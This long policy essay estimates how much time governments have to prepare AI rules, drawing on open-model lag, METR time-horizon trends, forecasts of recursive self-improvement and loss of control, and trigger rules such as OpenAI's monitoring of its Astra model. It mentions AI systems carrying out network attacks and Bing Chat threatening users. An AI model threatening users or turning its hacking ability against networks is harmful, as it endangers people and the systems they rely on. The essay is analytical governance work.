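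Testing for the virus went worse. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits in February 2020, while other laboratories needed federal permission to use their own tests. Regulators did not relax that requirement until 29 February. By then the country had lost several weeks when it needed to know how far the virus had spread. Having an institution in place was therefore not enough to ensure a fast response, and its ordinary procedures even slowed the response down.

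Ball argued that waiting would let legislators write a more precise law. The pandemic supports his claim that governments can act fast, but it gives little reason to expect precision from an unprepared government. Precise measures for AI depend more on testing than on shutdowns or payments. The British AI Security Institute could publish results on Mythos within a week because the government had created it in 2023 and it had already built its attack simulations. A country that founded such an institute on the day of the announcement would still have been setting it up a week later.

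### What can be improvised and what needs preparation

A government can take some steps within days or weeks. It can improvise an order to a particular company if an existing law covers it, ask a developer to delay a release, call the relevant people together, and send money through agencies that already make payments.

CAISI can also get some staff and money quickly. IFP says other agencies could pay CAISI to test models for them or lend it employees. The Commerce Department could also move money within the roughly $1.1 billion account that funds the laboratories of CAISI's parent agency, since about 70% of that account is flexible. But IFP calls the staff loans and testing payments piecemeal, and doubts that they would support even its limited version of CAISI.

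Trained evaluators, secure computers for dangerous tests and agreed audit methods take much longer, and a government can't buy them in an emergency. Only a legislature can create a legal power suited to AI, with a named decision-maker and a right of appeal. Preparing these things early commits a government to less than a restrictive rule would, because it can use the same evaluators whether the next danger is in hacking or biology, and the preparations are still useful if a model turns out to be harmless.

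Some preparations go out of date. IFP expects evaluation suites to last for many years before they need major updates, which seems optimistic. Mythos doubled its success rate in the British institute's network simulation within about five weeks, and a test that every new model passes is no longer useful for distinguishing between them. Keeping people who can build the next test is therefore more important than having a finished set. Bills also go out of date, but revising one is much quicker than writing a new one. Illinois could pass its law in May 2026 because legislators already had a draft, and they still had time to change the auditors' qualifications and the starting date.

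## How to estimate the time left

A government can estimate how long it can wait before starting on a rule by subtracting the rule's lead time from the time left until the expected harm. If officials expect a harm in 30 months and a binding rule takes 18, they can wait 12 months. If the result is negative, the rule will be late even if they start today.

Nobody knows either the date of the harm or the lead time exactly, and subtracting one average from another can hide a large risk. Suppose that the harm is equally likely to come in 10, 20, 32 or 58 months, an average of 30. The rule has a 50% chance of taking 18 months and a 25% chance each of taking 12 or 24. On average there are still 12 months to spare. But the rule will certainly be late if the harm comes in 10 months, and it has a 25% chance of being late if the harm comes in 20. The overall chance that it arrives too late is:

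0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.25, or about 31%

This probability is more useful than the average for deciding when to start, because only the early dates matter to that decision. If officials wait six months before they start, the probability rises to about 44%. If they instead learn that the last of the four dates is 100 months away rather than 58, the average time to spare grows by more than ten months, but the chance of being late is still 31%.

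The example assumes that the lead time doesn't depend on how quickly the danger approaches, but a visible scare might speed legislators up. If they always finished in 12 months when the harm was due in 20, the chance of being late would fall to 25%. A late rule may still prevent part of the harm, so a 31% chance of being late could be acceptable for a harm that builds up slowly but reckless for one that nobody can undo.

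### When each kind of harm can begin

The date of the harm depends on who or what would cause it.

| Source of the harm | Earliest date |
|---|---|
| The model itself, a careless employee or a thief, inside the developer | When the developer has a working model |
| A customer who gets around the safeguards | When the developer releases the model |
| Anyone who can download an open-weight model | The first model's release plus the diffusion lag |

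A government that asks how long it has before "dangerous AI" arrives is mixing up three dates: when a developer has a dangerous model working, when the developer releases it, and when an open-weight model catches up. Suppose these dates are 12, 14, and 18 to 21 months away. A rule that takes 18 months would be six months late for an accident inside the company and four months late for misuse by customers, but just in time for misuse by people who download the open-weight model.

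### How far behind open models are

The diffusion lag is short for general ability. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. The test is lenient because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of simulated re-estimates of the scores. The lag is six months if the open model must score higher.

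Even six months may be an underestimate. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so the comparison omits some of the most advanced closed models.

An average lag across many abilities may also be wrong for a particular danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking separately, and Epoch AI did the same later in the year.

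| What was compared | Open models from | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Hacking (AISI) | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | Spring and June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Epoch AI) | August 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

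AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases its 2026 figures mainly on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In "The Last Ones", the simulated network attack that Mythos was the first to finish, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI has fewer simulations than short tasks, so it considers the second result weaker evidence. CAISI, the American testing body, also concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

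One good score is poor evidence that a capability has spread. In August the lag briefly seemed to have disappeared. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and had beaten both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was behind both of them on a test of developing exploits for real vulnerabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier on an index of hacking ability.

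By these figures, open models would match Mythos roughly four to seven months after its announcement, between August and November 2026. AISI warned, however, that the lag on earlier models doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made. Epoch AI's October result supports that caution. It put GLM-5.3, which appeared in August, six to seven months behind the public frontier, which didn't yet include Mythos in January or February. The lag after a big jump may therefore be longer than the average.

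Models below the Mythos level can still do damage. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. These attacks don't need a frontier model, so waiting to regulate until open models match Mythos would be too late. Access also keeps widening after a model's weights are public. An earlier study found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

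A lag of four to seven months is valuable for defenders but usually too short for a legislature that starts work when the first closed model appears. OpenAI's Greg Brockman used the phrase "defenders window" for the period when companies can strengthen their systems before attackers get similar tools. His colleague Lehane cited the phrase in September and argued that policymakers face an analogous moment. But a software company can issue a patch within days, whereas the three state laws on frontier AI each took almost two years from proposal to enforceable duties.

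### What exists before release

Harm inside a developer can come earlier still, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Even officials may not know that a dangerous model exists. For example, Anthropic was already using Mythos internally about a month before the American government knew of it.

Anthropic's later models show how large this blind spot can be. METR examined the company's internal research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October. The oldest had existed for at least three months when METR published its findings on 5 November, so someone who estimated Anthropic's abilities from its public products would have relied on old information.

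Outsiders can't easily correct for this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, but legislators have to take those conclusions on trust. Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, a Swedish news report, mentions demands that at least the US Congress see the full text.

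Companies use models internally for varying lengths of time before release, so officials can't simply add a month to their estimates. A company may hold a model back to test it, to patch other people's software, or to keep an advantage over its competitors. When a company is more cautious about releasing models, officials can learn less from its releases about what it already has.

### An extrapolation from task length

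METR's time horizon is the most common basis for estimating when a future capability will arrive. In spring 2026 METR put an early version of Mythos at about 16 hours. A working month is about 160 hours, which is ten times as long, or about 3.3 doublings away. The arrival date depends on how long each doubling takes, and estimates of that differ by more than a factor of two.

| Time per doubling | Where the rate comes from | Time from 16 to 160 hours | Date, counted from March 2026 |
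|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2024 | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | Several later estimates from 2026 | 13 months | April 2027 |
| 7 months | The long-run trend, 2019 to 2025 | 23 months | February 2028 |

The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's 95% confidence interval for Mythos runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would reach 160 hours in 17 months starting from 8.5 hours, but in only 6 months starting from 55. The error in a single measurement therefore affects the estimate about as much as the choice of doubling time.

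Suppose the lead time is 18 to 24 months. A legislature that started in March 2026 would have a rule in force between September 2027 and March 2028. That would be soon enough only if horizons grew at the slow long-run rate. Even at that rate, a rule that took the full 24 months would be about a month late. A legislature that started in December 2026 would finish between June and December 2028, after every date in the table.

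#### A check against newer models

METR's new measurements, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), make it possible to test the extrapolation. The new test suite contains tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

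When Astra was released in September, the best public models had horizons of about 40 hours, or one working week, so 160 hours was two doublings away. At the new rate, two doublings take about 7 months, which puts the date in April 2027, the same month as in the middle row of the table. At seven months per doubling, it would be November 2027. The agreement is encouraging but not independent confirmation, since METR made both sets of measurements in a similar way. The most alarming version of the earlier estimate now looks wrong. If Mythos had been at 55 hours and horizons had doubled every four months, models would have reached 160 hours in September instead of about 40.

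If the usual diffusion lag holds, misuse of a month-long capability through open-weight models would come four to seven months after April 2027, between August and November 2027. A rule started in December 2026 would not take effect until well after that. At the slow rate, the misuse would come between March and June 2028, about when a rule that took 18 months would take effect.

### Weaknesses of the extrapolation

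The March figure is near the upper limit of what its test suite can measure. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on that suite unreliable, because too few of its tasks are long enough to distinguish strong models. The November suite has longer tasks, but the title of Kinniment and colleagues' paper states that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

METR's estimates of how long each task takes a person are also uncertain, because some are based on only a few attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong, calculated how these errors affect the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, AI could reach a given horizon almost five months earlier or later than estimated.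 The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that remains untested.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for the models, so a model could get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Part of the rapid growth in earlier years may therefore have been easy to achieve, which is a good reason to distrust a trend fitted to the whole period. This is less of a problem for the growth from about 5 hours in late 2025 to a working week in September 2026, because difficulty rises steadily with length throughout that range.

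#### Tests and real work

The 50% success rate matters more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. He found that, at 80% success, AI could handle real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. A popular way of estimating METR's 80% horizon from capability scores gives figures 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

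Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, so he wasn't choosing the least favourable number. Some of the gap is expected. METR explains that its human testers know as little about a task as a new employee would, while a researcher who knows the code works much faster. The test tasks also have clear instructions and an automatic check for success, which most real work lacks.

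A constant gap would only delay the date. For a factor of 33, the delay would be about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. But Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. If the gap keeps growing, adding a fixed delay won't correct the forecast.

OpenAI's figures at lower success rates are more impressive. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November 2026 update, estimates that the agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. The figures aren't a clean measure of ability, since researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. Still, they suggest that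 agents are getting better at hard tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at easy ones. Since attackers can often retry, the time left before misuse could be shorter than Naam's figures suggest.

#### Task length and danger

Reaching a 160-hour time horizon does not by itself make a model dangerous. A model with a month-long horizon on software tasks might be harmless in a laboratory, while one with a much shorter horizon might be dangerous on a company's network. METR also found exponential growth in time horizons in other fields, but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

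With Mythos, the danger came early. It could finish the 20-hour attack in "The Last Ones", so it could already attack weakly defended company networks in April 2026. The only time left was the diffusion lag and any delay added by the model's safeguards. For biology, the software horizon is hardly any use for estimating a date. Officials should start from the harm, find the test closest to it, and extrapolate from that test if they have enough results. Using the general horizon for every harm is easier, but the estimate may be wrong by years.

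### What forecasters expect

Forecasters' dates range from next year to the middle of the century. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI systems that rapidly take over AI research, is at the early end. Omni reported that after METR's report on Anthropic, Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, said he was very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. That would be between February and November 2027.

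Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, had later dates when its question list was last updated in July 2026. Its forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

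| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | Humanity could lose control of its future | Very worried about February to November 2027 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Human-level AI, on a demanding definition | 2047, if it comes before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

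The forecasts differ largely because they are about different events. The institute asked when AI would outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. A model could help thousands of people break into computers decades before it was a better judge, architect and diplomat than almost everyone. Lifland was describing a worry, not the date he considers most likely. None of these forecasts gives the date of a specific harm, which the subtraction requires, and officials can't infer from a median of 2050 how likely 2028 is.

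#### Whether AI will speed up AI research

The forecasters also disagree about the facts. Those who predict early dates expect AI to speed up its own development, and the best evidence for this view so far is METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Infobae's Spanish-language account of the report, adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the study.

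Zvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, less than a year away. He accepted that the estimates might be wrong or that obstacles might appear. METR had also cautioned that its index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

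The acceleration is also much less visible across the industry. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the frontier has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's own version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of Anthropic's progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but training compute is only one of those inputs. Zvi answers that the public record leaves out the models where the acceleration is clearest. Both readings are reasonable until more companies open their records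 to outsiders.

#### Those who expect slowing

Others expect progress to slow soon. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One argument for this concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers have recently gained a lot from it. A company that raises this training's share of its computing budget from 1% to 50% can do 50 times as much of it without spending more in total. After that, the training can grow hardly any faster than the budget itself.

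Reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement in METR's November update. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If judgement improves slowly, the need for human researchers will continue to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

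There is still no evidence of a general slowdown. METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, is shorter than the long-run average. METR explains that the curve can't show where growth will stop, because growth that eventually levels off looks exponential at first, and small differences in the early data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Anyone who expects a slowdown therefore needs a reason beyond the curve itself, such as the limit on training budgets.

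### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated progress on benchmarks. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. The best model at the time was at about 5 hours. By early March, she considered her forecast much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). She didn't take that figure literally, since its confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The roughly 40 hours that METR reported in November is at the upper edge of her original range, so she was right to correct herself, even though her first forecast wasn't wildly wrong.

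The Forecasting Research Institute has likewise acknowledged, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Transformer reported in June that the people the institute surveys had raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 only slightly between summer 2025 and spring 2026, by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a scale where 5 is a popular new app and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

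Zvi says METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up at Anthropic, and researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's central estimate was about 2 times, but the low end of its range, 1.3, would fit Greenblatt's forecast.

*AI 2027* predicted too much progress in what models could do alone and too little in how much they would help their developers. Naam writes that, on its original timeline, models would by now be completing tasks that take people months. METR puts the figure at about a week. If "months" means at least two, the forecast is at least three doublings too high, or about a year ahead of events. But Zvi reckons that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario.

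Whichever forecaster an official prefers, this record suggests that they should probably move experts' dates for benchmark results earlier. Judging by Naam's data, they should move forecasts of what AI will do in ordinary work later. The date of a harm usually depends on both, so the two corrections may partly cancel out.

### Why plateaus mislead

Visible progress often pauses for reasons unrelated to the technology, which makes the time left look longer. If task horizons double every four months and a company releases a model every eight, outsiders see no change for eight months and then a fourfold jump. Anyone who measures the trend shortly before a release will conclude that progress has stopped.

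Models can also exceed the range a test can measure. From early May until 20 November 2026, METR had no test suite that could reliably measure a horizon above 16 hours. At four months per doubling, the true horizon would have roughly tripled in that time, but an official who followed only the reliable measurements would have seen no increase.

Real plateaus are also possible. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argued that they might come from investors losing patience or from technical limits, and would probably be temporary. During a plateau, politicians lose interest in the risks and companies press them to remove rules so that growth can resume. Meanwhile, computing power keeps getting cheaper and more people train as engineers. When someone finds a better method, developers can apply all these resources at once. In Leicht's hypothetical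 example, if language models had first appeared when computing was 100 times more cost-efficient, they would have improved much faster and governments would have had much less time to respond.

Adoption can build up in the same way. The faults of early chatbots did little damage because hardly anyone depended on them. After a plateau, companies could put a new kind of model straight into services that millions of people already use. The new model might also have different weaknesses, so precautions developed for the old kind might not work.

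Leicht wrote this before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026, and no long plateau has tested his argument yet. A real plateau should still change the estimate somewhat. In the example at the start of this section, suppose officials come to believe there is a 30% chance of a plateau long enough to remove the danger of being late. The chance that their rule is late then falls from 31% to about 22%. That drop matters, but it would rarely justify stopping work on a rule they had thought necessary the month before.

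### Signs that would change the estimate

Some developments would be good reasons to think there is more time:

- Several new models in a row fall below METR's trend. At seven months per doubling instead of 3.6, a month-long horizon would arrive about seven months later. One weak model isn't enough, because the confidence intervals are so wide.
- Open models fall further behind in hacking, or their developers stop publishing the weights. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. A longer diffusion lag delays widespread misuse but does nothing about accidents inside a developer.
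- Agents remain unreliable in real research. OpenAI's succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor a training run, but in only 25% when they had to write code for the systems that run its models.

Others would suggest that there is less:

- METR's researchers start using evaluations that an AI model designed. That would weaken the argument that poor judgement will hold AI research back.
- Outside investigators find a speed-up like Anthropic's at a second company, especially one that was already at the frontier.
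- An open-weight model finishes "The Last Ones". The ability that caused alarm in April 2026 would then be available to anyone with enough computing power, without the safeguards of a closed model.
- The gap between finishing a model and releasing it grows. Officials who rely on public models would then have to subtract more months from their estimate.

Governments have little influence over most of these, but they can change the lead time. Cutting it from 24 months to 12 gains a year whenever the harm occurs, which is more than the difference between the fastest and the middle doubling times. In the opening example, if preparation shortened every possible lead time by six months, the chance of being late would fall from 31% to about 19%, even with no new information about AI.

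## Rules that take effect only when a capability appears

A government can do much of the slow work of making a rule before knowing whether it will need the rule. In the earlier example, the legislature's lead time was 24 months and the diffusion lag was nine, so the rule arrived 15 months after the capability had spread. If the legislature passes the law, agrees on standards and hires testers in advance, leaving only four months of work when the capability appears, the rule will take effect five months before the capability spreads. A trigger rule is meant to achieve this without burdening developers whose models are harmless.

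Instead of waiting, a legislature that doesn't want to regulate fully now can also make developers disclose what they know or pass a rule with an expiry date.

### The parts of a trigger rule

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained these rules that take effect only when a capability appears in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example is a model that can advise someone on chemical or biological weapons so well that the person has a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging one. He specifies that the person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Without such details, two honest testers could disagree about whether a model has the capability.

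The ideal test would involve making the weapon, so nobody can run it. Testers can instead give novices harmless laboratory tasks, as Hong and colleagues did, or ask the model exam questions. The quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably far from the dangerous capability, but passing doesn't prove that it has the capability. Karnofsky therefore recommends that the duties begin when a model seems to be getting close.

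Once the rules take effect, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet these conditions is not allowed to release the model or even keep it, so it would probably have to pause development when the warning signs appear.

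Karnofsky left open who would judge this. He expected companies to make voluntary commitments first and outside auditors to come later. He thought regulators might be able to build on tested practice after about two years, or around September 2026. The EU's AI Act already has its own trigger, for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

| Part of the rule | Karnofsky's example | EU AI Act |
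|---|---|---|
| Capability | Guiding a novice to a catastrophic weapon | Matching or exceeding the most advanced models |
| Test | Laboratory studies and quicker substitutes | Training with more than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption |
| Who runs it | The developer, later with outside auditors | The developer, which counts its own operations |
| Who decides | The company at first, perhaps a regulator later | The European Commission, after hearing any objection |
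| What follows | Strong safeguards and secure storage, or no release | Model testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
| How soon | Before the developer releases or stores the model | Notice to the Commission within two weeks |

The European rule is much easier to apply, but it depends on the size of a training run, not on what the model can do. The Commission can partly correct for this by designating models below the threshold or changing the threshold. President Trump's June 2026 order comes closer to a capability trigger because it relies on a classified hacking test, but it imposes no duties on developers when the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides that a model qualifies.

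Karnofsky thought such rules could appeal to people who disagree about the future. Those who expect the capability next year will expect strong safeguards soon, and those who think it will never appear will see little burden beyond the tests. Ball finds the compromise less attractive because he objects to the powers a new regulator would hold before the capability appears.

Trigger rules also don't suit every danger. Karnofsky concedes that harms that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to anticipate, and that governments may do better to react once they notice them. A trigger covers only dangers somebody has thought of. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six capabilities that might warrant a trigger.

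### Rules that produce evidence

A legislature can't write a good trigger without knowing what models can do, and developers hold much of that knowledge. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding strong evidence before requiring disclosure is self-defeating, because disclosure is how a government gets the evidence. They were responding to calls for "evidence-based" policy. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, opposed new kinds of regulation until people understood how much AI adds to the risks of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani, had argued that policies involving a heavy commitment should meet a high standard of evidence.

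Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

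They also think the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to publish, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Some harms are harder to measure than others. A long run of successes can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986. Much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics those companies have funded.

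Casper and colleagues' comparison with the tobacco industry is weaker. They quote appeals for more evidence from debates about smoking, climate change and AI, and the quotations do sound alike. But an industry would make such appeals whether or not its product was dangerous, so the resemblance is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. They also complain that five of the seventeen researchers had undisclosed ties to companies. Two of those five, Fei-Fei Li and Percy Liang, later worked on the California report, which recommended many of the same process rules. So at least some of the people asking for more evidence were willing to require companies to provide it.

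Bommasani and colleagues describe the approach in that report as "trust but verify", and each of their main instruments can find something that the others miss:

- Disclosure shows what a company knows and is willing to state publicly.
- Outside evaluation checks those statements. The report also wants legal protection for independent researchers, so that a company can't punish them for probing its models.
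- Whistleblower protection helps to bring out what managers would prefer to keep private.
- Incident reports reveal harms that appear only after release. They may also show that an existing regulator already has the power to respond, so that no new law is needed.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven governments against a list of 15 such measures. The EU had nine in place and five partly in place. The United States had one in place, its testing institute, and had proposed two more. Three American states have since adopted rules of this kind for frontier developers.

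#### Cost and growth

Critics object that these measures are expensive. Casper and colleagues reply that process rules usually cost much less than substantive ones and that leading developers have already promised to do much of the work. They also defend using compute thresholds to decide who must report, because a company wrongly included only has to do some unnecessary paperwork. That argument is convincing for registering a model, but less so for yearly outside audits like those in Illinois, which need qualified auditors and an agreed standard. The government must also pay experts to read the reports, since unread reports produce no evidence.

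A mistaken threshold does more damage in a rule that blocks releases than in one that requires reporting, because it keeps a harmless product off the market. A legislature could therefore use compute to decide who must report and capability tests to decide who must hold back a model.

Another objection to disclosure rules is that a legislature may later use the reports to justify restrictions. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that this happens, but argue that the restrictions would come from people persuaded by the evidence. They think it would be odd to protect a democracy from information about what it is consuming.

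This answers only part of the objection. One of their 15 measures would let courts compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. They want this to push companies toward the industry's best practice, and it might. But it would also turn a duty to publish into a standard of conduct, which judges could raise without another vote in the legislature. Incident reports also record harms but not benefits, so a large collection can make a useful technology look worse than it is.

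A legislature could limit how officials and courts may use the reports. Similarly, pilots in the United States have been able to report their mistakes to NASA in confidence since the 1970s, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't punish them for unintentional violations they report. Such limits encourage candour but give up some of the legal pressure that Casper and colleagues want. They point out that lawyers already advise companies not to write down dangers, since an opponent could use the document in court. If a duty to document risks comes with greater liability, companies may comply with long, vague reports.

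### Expiry dates and reviews

Ball and Clark both worried that early rules would be hard to remove. A sunset clause addresses this by ending a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Supporters then have to win a vote to keep the rule, whereas normally opponents have to win one to repeal it.

The Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the September 2001 attacks, shows how much expiry dates can achieve. Congress put an expiry date on 16 of the act's surveillance sections and made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two let investigators demand business records, and the NSA used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013. Congress had to vote when the section was next due to expire, and in 2015 it ended the bulk collection. The expanded power to demand records lapsed in 2020.

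An expiry date may not stop the regulatory ratchet, but it gives opponents a chance to bargain, and they used that chance well once they had evidence. People who worry about path dependence therefore have a reason to support disclosure rules too, because a legislature that has learned nothing new by the expiry date will probably renew the law.

A review clause is weaker because it makes officials examine the rule but leaves it in force if nobody acts on what they find. California's SB 53 requires a state department to advise every year, starting in 2027, on whether the law's definitions need updating. Bommasani and colleagues want officials to be able to change what a threshold measures, as well as its value. This matters for a law based on training compute, because raising the threshold won't help if compute no longer predicts capability.

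A rule with an expiry date could lapse during a political deadlock just as the danger arrives, and companies may put off expensive preparations if they expect it to lapse. Expiry dates make more sense for restrictions than for a testing institute, which takes years to rebuild. A legislature could also write a trigger rule that expires if no model meets the condition within, say, five years. People who think the danger is exaggerated would then know when the rule would end if they were right.

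### How Astra met OpenAI's trigger

Developers have been running trigger rules of their own since 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development as well. In hacking, Critical means that a model with suitable tools can do either of the following:

- Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them, without human help.
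- Plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its tests had not established that Astra was at that level. OpenAI immediately began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent and paused internal uses that didn't meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, 25 days later, it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

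Acting on "cannot rule out" shifts the burden of proof. The precaution applies until someone has ruled the danger out, rather than only once someone has proved it, so uncertainty leads to caution instead of favouring the developer. Whether that is better depends on the cost of the precaution. For the earlier rule that cost 10 and prevented a harm of 100, waiting until the danger was 90% certain would have been a bad mistake. If the rule had cost 60, acting at 10% would also have been a mistake. It therefore makes sense to start cheap precautions when nobody can rule out the danger, and to require better evidence for expensive ones.

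OpenAI did roughly this, though its precautions were somewhat burdensome. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. The safeguards may also mistakenly stop users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

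The trigger changed the terms of Astra's release but didn't prevent it. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, two days after the designation, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Supporters of trigger rules can say this is how the rules should work, with safeguards in place before release. Critics can reply that the 27 days between the first warning and the release gave outsiders very little time to check the safeguards.

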